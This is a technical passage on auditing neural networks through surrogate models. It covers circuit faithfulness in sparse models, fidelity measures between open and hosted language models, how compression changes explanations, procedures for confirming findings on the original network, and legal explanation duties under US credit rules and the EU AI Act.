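An auditor who uses this method relies on two surrogates. The bridged sparse model stands in for the dense one, and the pruned circuit stands in for the sparse model. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) examines the second substitution. Drori trained his own sparse models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that their circuits are smaller than those of dense models. But on one of his three tasks, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the reduction was modest.

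He then used the pruning procedure to look for a circuit that performs an absurd task: predicting "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 units that did this with over 95 per cent accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 units. So by choosing which units to delete, the procedure can produce behaviour that the model was never trained to show.

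Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right continuation is "him". In the sentences used for pruning, the two people were always opposite sexes, so a circuit could succeed by using the first name, or by using the second and choosing the opposite pronoun. Drori pruned the same model 100 times with different seeds, and 77 of the circuits reached the target loss. Many of these failed almost completely when both people were the same sex, although the unpruned model was right 81 per cent of the time. An auditor relying on one of those failing circuits would have wrongly predicted the model's behaviour on same-sex sentences.

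Drori blames the pruning, not the sparse training. He set deleted units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages, and he says averages might have given more faithful but much larger circuits. Any auditor who has the sparse model can repeat his check by running the circuit and the complete model on inputs not used in the pruning.

Comparing circuits between sparse and dense models is harder still. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained dense and sparse versions of one transformer to choose the next step in short logical proofs. The circuits of the dense model and of one with 75 per cent of its weights at zero shared few connections, sometimes hardly more than random circuits would. The two models' ten highest-scoring attention heads overlapped heavily, but the overlap fell sharply once Sheng and Fu broke ties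 between equally scored heads at random. Low overlap gives no support to the assumption that a circuit found in one model exists in the other, though it doesn't prove that the models use different algorithms, since two networks can carry out the same step in different places.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger share than in dense models. This makes the sparse model better to study, but an explanation of one of its weights may have no counterpart in the dense model. In a post on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao says that having to train a new model is a drawback he accepts because the circuits are so clean.

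## Measuring whether the surrogate's explanations match the original's

An auditor can measure how well a surrogate's explanations match the original's by explaining the same predictions in both models and correlating the results. Chlenski and colleagues at Meta did this for eleven language models, five whose internals they could examine and six they could reach only through interfaces. Their surrogates were existing models rather than retrained copies of the original, but the method works for any surrogate.

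### What log-odds reveal about a closed model

Some interfaces return the log-probabilities of a few likely next tokens. The model computes these from its final internal representation, a list of numbers $z$, and a fixed vector $u_t$ for each token $t$:

$$\log P(t) = z \cdot u_t - C$$

The constant $C$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It depends on every token in the vocabulary, so an outsider who sees only a few of them can't calculate it. For a true-or-false question she doesn't need to, because $C$ cancels when she subtracts one log-probability from the other:

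$$\ell = \log P(\text{true}) - \log P(\text{false}) = z \cdot (u_{\text{true}} - u_{\text{false}}) = z \cdot v$$

This difference is the log-odds, and $v$ is the readout direction, so two numbers from the interface measure the hidden representation along the one direction that determines the answer.

If the auditor deletes a sentence from the prompt, the representation changes from $z$ to $z'$. The sentence's attribution is the resulting change in log-odds. With $\Delta z = z - z'$,

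$$\Delta\ell = \Delta z \cdot v = \lVert\Delta z\rVert \, \lVert v\rVert \cos(\Delta z, v)$$

The length of $v$ is fixed, so an attribution depends on how far the representation moves and on the cosine between that movement and the readout direction. Suppose $v$ has length 2 in two models, and deleting a sentence moves both representations by 5. If the cosine is 0.1 in one model and −0.1 in the other, the attributions are +1 and −1, so the sentence is evidence for "true" in the first model and for "false" in the second.

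### Four levels of agreement

Chlenski and colleagues define four levels of fidelity. Prediction fidelity compares the two models' log-odds, and attribution fidelity compares their attributions. Mechanistic fidelity compares internal quantities, such as the two factors above or the attention each model gives to a sentence. Cross-level fidelity measures how well the surrogate's internals predict the original's attributions, which researchers need to know when they study an open model to explain a closed one.

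Each measure is a squared correlation, $r^2$. It ignores scale, so a surrogate whose attributions are each three times too large can still score 1. It also ignores sign, so a surrogate that reversed the sign of every attribution would score 1. An auditor should therefore check that the correlation is positive.

The models with two noisy readings show that a surrogate can score high on the first level and lower on the second. Setting $x_1$ to zero changes the two-feature model's output by $0.625x_1$ and the $x_1$-only model's output by $0.909x_1$. Setting $x_2$ to zero changes them by $0.3125x_2$ and 0. Prediction fidelity is 0.97, but attribution fidelity over both readings is 0.79. Even 0.79 overstates the match for a surrogate that ignores $x_2$, because most of the variation in the attributions comes from $x_1$.

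The main experiment used BoolQ, a benchmark of 3,270 prompts, each with a passage and a true-or-false question about it. The researchers deleted one sentence at a time from the instructions, the passage and the question, which gave 27,516 deletions per model. The eleven models were four sizes of Qwen 2.5, four Llama models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

| Level | Formula (surrogate $S$, original $O$) | Access to the original | Median |
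|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | $r^2(\ell_S, \ell_O)$ | Log-probabilities | 0.718 |
| Attribution | $r^2(\Delta\ell_S, \Delta\ell_O)$ | Log-probabilities | 0.451 |
| Mechanistic: size of the change | $r^2(\lVert\Delta z_S\rVert, \lVert\Delta z_O\rVert)$ | Internals | 0.843 |
| Mechanistic: alignment | $r^2(\cos_S, \cos_O)$ | Internals | 0.201 |
| Mechanistic: attention | $r^2(\alpha_S, \alpha_O)$ | Internals | 0.904 |
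| Cross-level: attention to attribution | $r^2(\alpha_S, \Delta\ell_O)$ | Log-probabilities | 0.002 |

*Medians on BoolQ, from Chlenski and colleagues. The first two rows cover all 55 pairs of models, the mechanistic rows cover the ten pairs of models with accessible internals, and the last row uses those models' attention ($\alpha$) to predict every other model's attributions.*

Prediction fidelity was higher than attribution fidelity for all 55 pairs. When the surrogate's internals were accessible and the original's weren't, median prediction fidelity was 0.669 and median attribution fidelity was 0.404. Median attribution fidelity was only slightly higher when the surrogate came from the original's own family (0.489) than when it came from a different one (0.439).

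When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, prediction fidelity was 0.719 but attribution fidelity fell to 0.168. The drop was about as large among the five models that give the same output every time, so random variation between runs can't explain it. Findings about which words a surrogate relies on are therefore much less likely to hold for the closed model than findings about sentences.

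### How pooling inflates prediction fidelity

Prediction fidelity pools prompts whose correct answer is "true" with prompts whose correct answer is "false". This raises the correlation between models that tend to answer correctly, even if they have nothing else in common. The gap between 0.718 and 0.451 therefore may not mean that the models' answers are more alike than the reasons behind them.

Suppose half the correct answers are "true". Two models each give log-odds of +2 on those prompts and −2 on the others, plus independent noise with a variance of 1. Among prompts with the same correct answer, the two models' log-odds are uncorrelated. Over all prompts, though, their covariance is 4 and each has a variance of 5, so $r^2$ is (4/5)², or 0.64, even though the models share only a tendency to be right.

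Attributions mostly escape this effect. The log-odds before and after a deletion both include the same +2 or −2, so subtracting one from the other removes it. Chlenski and colleagues recalculated both measures on subsets of the prompts:

| Prompts | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity | Pairs in which prediction fidelity is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 | 55 of 55 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 | 52 of 55 |
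| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 | 19 of 55 |
| Both models right, "true" | 0.214 | 0.559 | 3 of 55 |
| Both models right, "false" | 0.197 | 0.508 | 2 of 55 |

Among prompts with the same correct answer, measured agreement between the models is nearly as high for attributions as for answers. Among those that both models also get right, it is higher for attributions. This reversal is partly a selection effect, because keeping only prompts on which both models' log-odds have the right sign narrows the range of the log-odds, and a narrower range usually lowers a correlation. We therefore shouldn't conclude that models agree more on reasons than on answers. The two measures also aren't on a common scale, so the gap between them is weak evidence for either conclusion. The attribution fidelity of about 0.45 is more reliable, and it means that a surrogate's attributions leave more than half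 of the variation in the original's unexplained.

Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing among surrogates. Across the 55 pairs, its rank correlation with attribution fidelity was 0.94.

### A floor and a ceiling

A fidelity of 0.45 is hard to judge without knowing how high two models would score for trivial reasons and how high a model would score against itself.

To estimate the floor, the researchers shuffled one model's attributions among sentences with the same role and position in the prompt, the same correct answer, and the same answers from both models. The shuffled attributions can't reflect a sentence's content, yet $r^2$ was still 0.175. Nearly all of this came from the question, because deleting it moves any model away from the answer it gave. Using only sentences from the passage gives a better measure of agreement about evidence, with a floor of 0.017 and an observed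 median of 0.404.

For the ceiling, they ran every model five times. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two runs of the same model, then, assuming independent noise,

$$F_{\text{attr}}(S, O) \le \rho_S\, \rho_O$$

The lowest ceiling was 0.953 × 0.958 = 0.913, for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so random variation between runs accounts for almost none of the disagreement.

The same controls make some of the internal agreement less impressive. Deleting an instruction changes every model's representation a lot, so shuffling the sizes of the changes among sentences with the same role and position still gives an $r^2$ of 0.681, compared with the observed 0.843. For passage sentences, the observed $r^2$ was 0.599, and shuffling gave 0.046.

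The figure of 0.002 also slightly understates how informative attention is, because attention is never negative and so can't indicate whether a sentence supports "true" or "false". When the researchers ignored the sign of the attributions, average attention explained 0.199 of the variance in their size, or 0.136 on passage sentences. The size of the surrogate's internal change explained more, at 0.425 on passage sentences. So attention gives some indication of how much a sentence matters, but the near-perfect agreement between models' attention patterns is no reason to think their attributions agree.

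### When Qwen explains GPT-4o

An auditor who can delete sentences from a prompt and obtain the original's log-odds already has the original's attributions for the prompts she has tested. She needs the surrogate for other prompts, or for questions about internals, so it would help to know from the surrogate alone when to trust it.

Chlenski and colleagues tried this with Qwen 2.5-14B as the surrogate and GPT-4o as the original. They ranked the prompts by support, the largest attribution in favour of Qwen's own answer that any single passage sentence received. Qwen's most influential passage sentence was also GPT-4o's for 82 per cent of prompts in the top third, compared with 47 per cent of the rest.

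Picking a passage sentence at random would match GPT-4o's choice on 29 per cent of the prompts in the top third. Picking the sentence that shares the most content words with the question would match on 63 per cent, without a surrogate. Qwen's 82 per cent is therefore 19 percentage points better than word-matching, which is useful but a much smaller advantage than a reader might assume from the 82 per cent alone.

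A model can be confident without relying on any one sentence, and ranking prompts by Qwen's confidence instead of its support didn't help. Across the six hosted models, which the team reached through interfaces, the median match was 57 per cent for the third of prompts where Qwen was most confident and 61 per cent for the rest.

The method works poorly on two kinds of prompt that auditors care about, those Qwen answers "false" and those the hosted model gets wrong. When Qwen answered "false", high support raised the match only modestly, to between 53 and 68 per cent depending on the hosted model. The evidence for "false" is often something the passage leaves out, which deleting text cannot reveal. When the hosted model made a mistake, the explanations matched on 66 to 80 per cent of high-support prompts if Qwen made the same mistake. That fell to 40 to 49 per cent if Qwen answered correctly,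 no better than on low-support prompts, so Qwen's explanations are a poor guide to the causes of mistakes it doesn't share.

There are other reasons for caution. Deleting one sentence at a time misses redundant evidence. If two sentences each state the answer, deleting either may change nothing, and both will seem unimportant. BoolQ allows only two answers, while open-ended text has no single pair of tokens to compare. The figures come from separately trained models, so they aren't estimates for a refitted last layer or a fine-tuned copy. According to the paper's statement on AI use, a language model wrote most of the two appendices that contain the floor, the ceiling and the case study, and the researchers checked them.

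### Compressed copies

Developers often study a network at full precision but deploy a compressed copy. The compressed copy then counts as the original, because it is the one in use, and the full-precision network counts as the surrogate. A common compression method is quantization, which rounds the weights so that each takes 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 or 32.

In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026) quantized five image classifiers and compared their explanations with those of the full-precision versions. They used LIME and Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse heat map from the last convolutional layer.

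| Network | Grad-CAM, 8-bit | LIME, 8-bit | LIME, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| VGG19 | 0.982 | 0.963 | 0.831 |
| ResNet18 | 0.878 | 0.825 | 0.556 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.811 | 0.384 | 0.284 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.670 | 0.228 | 0.109 |

*Average correlation with the full-precision network's explanation, from Rabbi and colleagues.*

Quantization lowered accuracy only marginally, so comparing accuracy wouldn't have revealed the change in EfficientNet-B0's explanations. Comparing confidence scores might have, since the network's confidence on one example image fell from 0.924 to 0.539 at 8 bits. The study covers only two small tasks with two classes each, pizza against steak and bikes against bicycles. LIME also samples its altered images at random, so some of the disagreement between explanations could be sampling noise.

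On images that only the quantized network got wrong, the two heat maps were negatively correlated on average. Rabbi and colleagues conclude that new mistakes usually come with a shift in the regions the network uses. That may be right, but the maps would differ anyway if each one explains the class its own network predicted, because they would be explaining opposite answers.

*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) tested whether dictionary features survive rounding in Gemma 2 2B, an open language model. It applied one fixed sparse autoencoder to the full-precision and rounded versions of the model, and counted a feature as surviving if its activations in the two versions had a correlation above 0.9. Of the active features, 99.1 per cent survived at 8 bits, 81.3 per cent at 7 bits, 51.3 per cent at 6 bits and 12.4 per cent at 4 bits. The active features that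 did not survive at 6 bits all still had correlations of at least 0.5, so rounding had degraded them without destroying them.

At 7 bits the model predicted text better than at full precision, with 5.6 per cent lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text). At 6 bits perplexity rose by 4.0 per cent when the model read the text in short separate blocks, but fell below its full-precision level when the model had more context. A developer who relied on perplexity could therefore have missed the damage at either precision. The rounding method was the simplest available, and more careful methods might do less harm. Duan also found that features with higher peak activations in the full-precision model were much more likely to survive at 6 bits. In the quarter of features with the highest peaks, 92 per cent survived, compared with 5 per cent in the lowest quarter.

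Pruning, which deletes weights, can change a model surprisingly little when judged by reconstruction error, a looser measure. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), an autoencoder trained on Gemma 3 1B failed to reconstruct 1.1 per cent of the variance in that model's activations. The figure was 2.4 per cent after the pruning method Wanda deleted half the weights, and 7.7 per cent after the simpler method of deleting the smallest ones. But good reconstruction doesn't show that each feature still responds to the same things.

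Some studies of compression instead measure faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation fits the model it came from. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, removed up to 16 attention layers from five language models and found that the faithfulness of LIME and Shapley explanations often changed while accuracy held steady. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) found that quantization left the faithfulness of models' own written explanations largely unchanged. Two models can have faithful explanations that disagree, so neither result establishes that a finding on the uncompressed model carries over to the compressed one.

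### Retrained copies

How well the explanations of retrained copies match also depends on how specific those explanations are. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) retrained networks that plan delivery routes, using four seeds for each design. Two copies agreed on the most important stop about half the time. They agreed on the most important family of features 95 to 99 per cent of the time for one design, but about 63 per cent of the time for others under one set of routing rules.

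*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compared retrained models only on inputs where they predicted the same class. Models with more similar predictions didn't reliably have more similar attributions. This seems to conflict with the rank correlation of 0.94 among the language models, but those models ranged from a very weak one to strong commercial ones. Prediction fidelity can identify a bad surrogate in such a mixed group, but it is less useful for choosing among copies that are about equally good.

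### A measuring procedure

1. Match the measure to the claim. For a claim about evidence in a passage, delete passage sentences. For a claim about instructions, change the instructions. When Chlenski and colleagues rewrote the instructions for a harder reasoning task, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had a prediction fidelity of 0.84, but the changes in their log-odds had an $r^2$ of only 0.095.
2. Run both models on the same inputs at about the same time, and record missing values. Gemini gave identical outputs in five runs, but these had a correlation of only 0.925 with attributions collected two months earlier, because the hosted model had changed. Interfaces also leave out unlikely answers. Filling those gaps with an extreme value cut the median attribution fidelity between open and hosted models from 0.404 to 0.165, so it is better to exclude the affected inputs and report how many there were.
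3. Set a ceiling by repeating the whole measurement on one model, including any random steps in the explanation method. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found that on its two larger datasets, changing the seed of the Shapley estimator altered explanations more than retraining the model with a new seed did. A low score there may be the estimator's fault.
4. Set a floor by shuffling attributions among parts of the input with the same role. For overlap between top features, calculate the chance level: two random rankings of 20 features share a quarter of their top five on average.
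5. Report results separately for each correct answer, and for inputs where both models are right, one is right, or neither is. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) gives an algorithm that does part of this for retrained copies. It trains each copy with a different portion of the data left out, then keeps the cases where both copies are right apart from those where only one is.
6. Compare the surrogate with a baseline that uses no model, such as word overlap for text or an edge filter for photographs. If the baseline does as well, the surrogate has added nothing.
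7. Report the spread across inputs as well as the average, especially for the group that the finding is about. To calculate the uncertainty, resample whole prompts instead of individual sentences, because sentences from the same prompt aren't independent.

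## Confirming a finding on the original network and deciding when the gap matters

Fidelity measures how well a surrogate's explanations match the original network's on average, so a surrogate with high fidelity can still be wrong about the single finding in a bug report. An auditor who can query the original network can usually find out whether the finding holds by testing it there.

### Testing one finding

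With the fence as the example, the test has five steps:

1. Restate the finding as a prediction about the original. "The refitted layer has a large weight on a fence feature" is a fact about the surrogate. "Pasting a fence into a photograph often makes the deployed classifier answer 'ballplayer'" is a prediction that could turn out to be false.
2. Fix the test and the threshold beforehand. The team might pick 100 photographs without ballplayers, and decide that the finding holds if fences turn at least 10 more answers into "ballplayer" than other pasted objects do.
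3. Intervene on the original by editing the input or ablating a deep feature. If neither is possible, compare matched groups of real inputs.
4. Run the same test on features chosen at random.
5. Report every finding tested, including those that failed.

Choosing the threshold is difficult. Liu and Yang fixed their judging rules before running any of their stroke-model audit. A reported jump in risk passed only if the stroke model's average log-odds changed by at least 0.25 at the reported cut-off. Of the language model's 655 failed reports, 412 described an effect that was present on average, in the right direction and at least half as large as reported, but smaller than 0.25. Another 79 described an effect that the stroke model showed for at least 5 per cent of patients. A test of the average effect was poorly suited to such claims, so the prediction in step 1 should specify how large the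 effect is and which inputs it concerns.

Liu and Yang caught other mistakes by reviewing and trying out their tests before the first run. Their audit script failed to find any planted subgroup in a simulation, and one risk factor they had planned to reverse had almost no effect in the model. They corrected both problems before they had any results that could influence the corrections. An auditor can similarly practise on a feature whose effect she already knows.

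The choice of intervention depends on the claim. Pasting in a fence tests the whole network, while ablating a deep feature tests a single unit. If she replaces deep feature $j$ with its average, the original's score for class $k$ changes by

$$\Delta \text{score}_k = w_{kj}\,(\bar{a}_j - a_j)$$

where $w_{kj}$ is the *original's* weight, $a_j$ is the feature's activation and $\bar{a}_j$ is its average. Because the last layer is linear, she can calculate this from recorded activations without running the network again.

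The two interventions can give different results. If fences activate three units and the surrogate uses only one of them, ablating that unit in the original may barely change the answer, while pasting in a fence still changes it through the other two. The claim about fences then holds for the original even though the claim about the unit doesn't. Comparing real photographs with and without fences avoids artificial edits, but the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, photographs with fences probably show more sports grounds.

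Random features are a necessary control because almost any edit can change some answers. A pasted umbrella would cover part of the photograph, just as a pasted fence does. Suppose fences change 20 of 100 answers to "ballplayer" and other objects of the same size change 5. The difference is 15 points, with a 95 per cent interval of about 6 to 24 if we treat the two sets of edits as independent. That exceeds the team's threshold of 10 points, although the true difference could be below it. The "christianity" test on toxic comments had no such control.

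Failed findings belong in the report because readers need them to judge the successes. If an irrelevant feature passes the test 5 per cent of the time, a team that tests 20 irrelevant features will confirm one by chance, on average. If the report mentioned only that one, the result would look like a discovery.

### What different kinds of access allow

Chlenski and colleagues propose a "principle of least privilege" for comparing models: a measurement should use no more access to the original network than is necessary to test the claim. Scores are enough to test whether one sentence drives an answer, but testing a claim about a deep feature requires access to the network's internals.

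| Access to the original | What the auditor can do | What she can't test directly |
|---|---|---|
| Full (weights and activations) | Edit inputs, ablate deep features, look up weights | Nothing in principle, though combinations of features may be too numerous |
| Scores only | Edit inputs and measure how far the score moves | Claims about deep features or intermediate steps |
| Labels only | Edit inputs and count changed decisions | The same claims, and effects too small to change a decision |

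When an auditor sees only the model's labels, the measured effect of a feature depends on how many cases lie near the cut-off between them. Suppose a lender uses the two-feature model from earlier and approves everyone whose output exceeds a cut-off. Adding 2 to $x_2$ always raises the output by 0.625. If the outputs follow a bell curve, this changes 24 per cent of decisions when the cut-off is 0, but only 6 per cent when it is 2. An auditor who saw only the 6 per cent might conclude that $x_2$ hardly matters.

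She can learn more by changing another input until the decision flips. Adding 2 to $x_2$ lowers the value of $x_1$ that an applicant needs for approval by 1, whatever the cut-off. She can therefore infer, without seeing any scores, that the weight on $x_2$ is half the weight on $x_1$.

Some language models pick their answers at random, in proportion to the probabilities they compute, so an auditor can get a rough score by repeating a question. If a model answers "true" 80 times out of 100, and 60 times out of 100 after the auditor deletes a sentence, its estimated log-odds fall from 1.39 to 0.41. The sentence's attribution is about 0.98, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.35 to 1.6. This may be precise enough to confirm a large effect, but ranking twenty sentences this way would take many more queries.

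### Features missing from the surrogate

When the surrogate uses a feature, one test can check whether the original uses it too. Ruling out other features is harder, because the original may use features that the surrogate doesn't, and the surrogate gives no indication of which ones to test.

The sparse final layer is an extreme case, because Wong and colleagues fit it without using the weights of the original's final layer. If an engineer accidentally multiplied one of those weights by ten, the deployed classifier might make serious mistakes, but the fitting procedure would return the same sparse layer. A fault in the original's final layer can't show up in this surrogate unless fitting to the same features and labels reproduces it.

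An imitating surrogate can reveal such a fault because it learns from the original's outputs. To find out how often it does, the auditor can plant known faults in copies of the original, build a surrogate of each copy, and count the faults she finds. In a similar test by Liu and Yang, a language model found the planted flaw in 23 of 24 models. Its three runs on each model always agreed, so Liu and Yang treated the result as 24 observations instead of 72, which gave a 95 per cent interval of 80 to 99 per cent. The flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversals, with an average effect of 0.29 in the unaltered model, compared with 0.44 to 1.75 for the others. A high success rate on large planted faults is therefore weak evidence about small faults, or about kinds that nobody thought to plant.

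### Estimating how many features are missing

The random features in step 4 have a second use, because they give an estimate of how many important features the surrogate lacks. Take a hypothetical audit of a network with 2,048 deep features and a surrogate that uses 20 of them:

1. The auditor tests all 20 on the original, and 14 matter.
2. She draws 200 features at random from the other 2,028 and runs the same test. Four of them matter.
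3. Four in 200 is 2 per cent, and 2 per cent of 2,028 is about 41.

The share of important features that the surrogate found is therefore

$$\frac{14}{14 + 2028 \times \frac{4}{200}} = \frac{14}{54.6} \approx 0.26$$

or about a quarter. A count of four is small, so the uncertainty is large:

| | Low end of 95% interval | Estimate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the other 2,028 that matter | 0.55% | 2% | 5.04% |
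| Important features missed | 11 | 41 | 102 |
| Share of important features found | 56% | 26% | 12% |

The surrogate is still a very good guide to which features to test. Seventy per cent of the features it uses matter in the original, compared with about 2 per cent of the rest, so a feature from its list is about 35 times as likely to matter. But the auditor can't conclude that the original has no other important features. Even if none of the 200 had mattered, the upper end of the interval would have been 1.8 per cent, or 37 features. And if exactly one important feature remained among the 2,028, she would have to test 1,927 of them for a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

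For the estimate, she needs a fixed standard for whether a feature matters, such as changing the original's answer on at least 1 per cent of photographs. If she instead decided that a feature matters when its effect exceeds that of 95 per cent of random features, about 5 per cent of the random sample would qualify by definition, and the estimate would be useless.

False alarms also strongly affect the estimate. If one irrelevant feature in a hundred passes the test by chance, about two of the four that passed in her sample are probably false alarms. The estimate of missed features then falls to about 20, and the share found rises to about 41 per cent. Retesting the four on new photographs would take little effort and remove much of this doubt.

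A computer could ablate all 2,048 deep features one at a time, so she wouldn't need a sample for that. Sampling is useful when each test involves manual work, such as figuring out what a feature responds to and editing photographs to match. With full access, she can get a better estimate by first testing every feature with a large weight in the original and then sampling from the rest.

Testing features one at a time can miss those that duplicate one another, even with unlimited computing time. The 2,028 remaining features form more than two million pairs, and some redundant groups contain more than two features. The estimate of 41 therefore covers only features that matter on their own.

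### When the gap matters

Whether an auditor needs to do all this depends on what she will use the finding for.

| Use of the surrogate | How much the gap matters | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming that the deployed model is free of a fault | Much | The original may use features that the surrogate lacks |
| Repairing a fault | Much | Changing the surrogate's weights leaves the original's weights as they were |
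| Explaining a decision to the person affected | Much | The explanation has to fit the model that made the decision, on that person's case |
| Predicting behaviour on unusual inputs | Much | Models that agree on ordinary inputs can differ on others |
| Generating hypotheses | Little | A wrong hypothesis costs one test on the original |
| Studying the data | Little | Any model that predicts well can show which features are informative |
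| Deploying the surrogate itself | Little | The findings then describe the model in use |

Generating hypotheses is safe only if somebody tests them, and there can be many to test. In Liu and Yang's study, the language model listed an average of 17 problems per run on models without a planted flaw. Even the problem it listed first passed the check in only 6 of those 24 runs. But on models with a planted flaw, the flaw was listed first in 68 of the 69 runs that found it. An auditor with little time should therefore start at the top of the list, but shouldn't assume that the top item is real.

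For someone studying the data, testing a finding on new data matters more than choosing between surrogate and original. Liu and Yang also ran a simple regression scan of the training data, and 28 per cent of the scan's unexpected relationships held in later patients, against 11 per cent of those that the language model found in the stroke models. The scan had an advantage because its list was shorter and contained only its strongest candidates. When they first removed relationships that failed a check on the training data, the figures were 33 per cent for the scan and 30 per cent for the language model, so studying the models had brought little benefit over studying the data directly.

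### A repair that doesn't reach the original

Suppose the team decides to fix the fence problem. In the refitted layer, one deep feature, A, responds to fences and has a weight of 0.4 for "ballplayer". Features B and C also respond to fences, but the sparsity penalty has set their weights to zero. In the original layer, A, B and C have weights of 0.15, 0.10 and 0.10. Pasting a fence into a photograph raises each feature's activation by 2.

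| State of the model | Rise in "ballplayer" score from a fence |
|---|---|
| Surrogate before the repair | 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 |
| Surrogate with A removed | 0 |
| Original, untouched | 2 × (0.15 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 0.7 |
| Original with A removed | 2 × (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.4 |

The engineer removes A from the surrogate, finds that pasting in fences no longer has an effect, and closes the bug report. But the deployed classifier still has all its weights, so nothing has changed for users. A more careful engineer also removes A from the original, but more than half of the effect remains because B and C still have their weights there. He couldn't have found B and C by studying the surrogate, since it doesn't use them.

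He would have found the problem by running the edited photographs through the original network after the repair. He should also check photographs of real ballplayers, because A may have helped the network recognise something besides fences. If he retrains the original instead of editing it, he gets a new network and has to run both checks on it.

A repair that works in one network can also lose much of its effect in another, as Neuhaus and colleagues found when they extended theirs from an adversarially trained network to an ordinary one.

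### Explanations required by law

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, American lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit. In *Comment for 1002.9*, part of its official interpretation of the regulation, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau requires these reasons to accurately describe "the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender used a scoring system, it may give only factors that the system scored, and it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. If it combined a score with human judgement, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed.

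The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it can choose among methods for selecting the reasons. One method the comment describes is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, then list the factors with the largest shortfalls. A lender could presumably use a surrogate to help select reasons, as long as those reasons are accurate for the system that refused the applicant.

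A surrogate can fail this requirement even when it leads to the same decision as the original. Suppose the lender uses the two-feature model, the two readings are credit ratings from different agencies, and the lender refuses anyone whose output is below −0.4. An applicant has ratings of −0.5 and −1.5, which contribute −0.31 and −0.47 to the output, so the lender refuses her mainly because of the second rating. The $x_1$-only surrogate's output for her is −0.45, which also means refusal, but it is based only on the first rating. A notice written from the surrogate would cite the first rating, which the lender's model did score, and omit the second, which mattered more.

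To avoid such an omission, the lender has to look for reasons that the surrogate lacks. This is easier than in the audit of 2,048 deep features, because a credit model may have only a few dozen inputs, and the lender can test each one on the original for every refused applicant. A short list of reasons can still mislead. Wong and colleagues compare listing a layer's top features to the "principal reason" explanations that the credit industry uses. On toxic comments, their dense layer was 83 per cent accurate with all its features, but only 55 per cent accurate with the top five.

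The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular on complex algorithms, was more explicit about surrogates. It stated that a lender couldn't excuse inaccurate reasons by saying its model was too complicated to understand. A footnote added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. A Federal Register notice (2025) withdrew the circular, along with dozens of other guidance documents, effective 12 May 2025. The notice called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and gave general reasons, such as reducing the compliance burden, but identified no error in the circular.

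The withdrawal didn't repeal Regulation B, so lenders still have to describe the factors they actually scored. The CFPB has since amended the regulation, effective 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, lists changes to the rules on disparate impact, discouraging applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, but none to the notices lenders send after a refusal.

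Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that seriously affect them. The organisation that used the AI system has to explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the right also covers decisions in which a human took part. An explanation of a surrogate meets this duty only if it is also true of the system the organisation used.

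It is less clear when people can start to rely on Article 86. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the Act began to apply generally in August 2026, as planned. But an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the requirements for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III until 2 December 2027. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it seems to have applied since 2 August 2026. However, the right concerns high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. A court may have to decide whether somebody refused a loan today can already use the right.

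A lender that replaces its model may still have to explain refusals made with the old one, so it should keep the old weights and the applicants' inputs for as long as it may have to give reasons.
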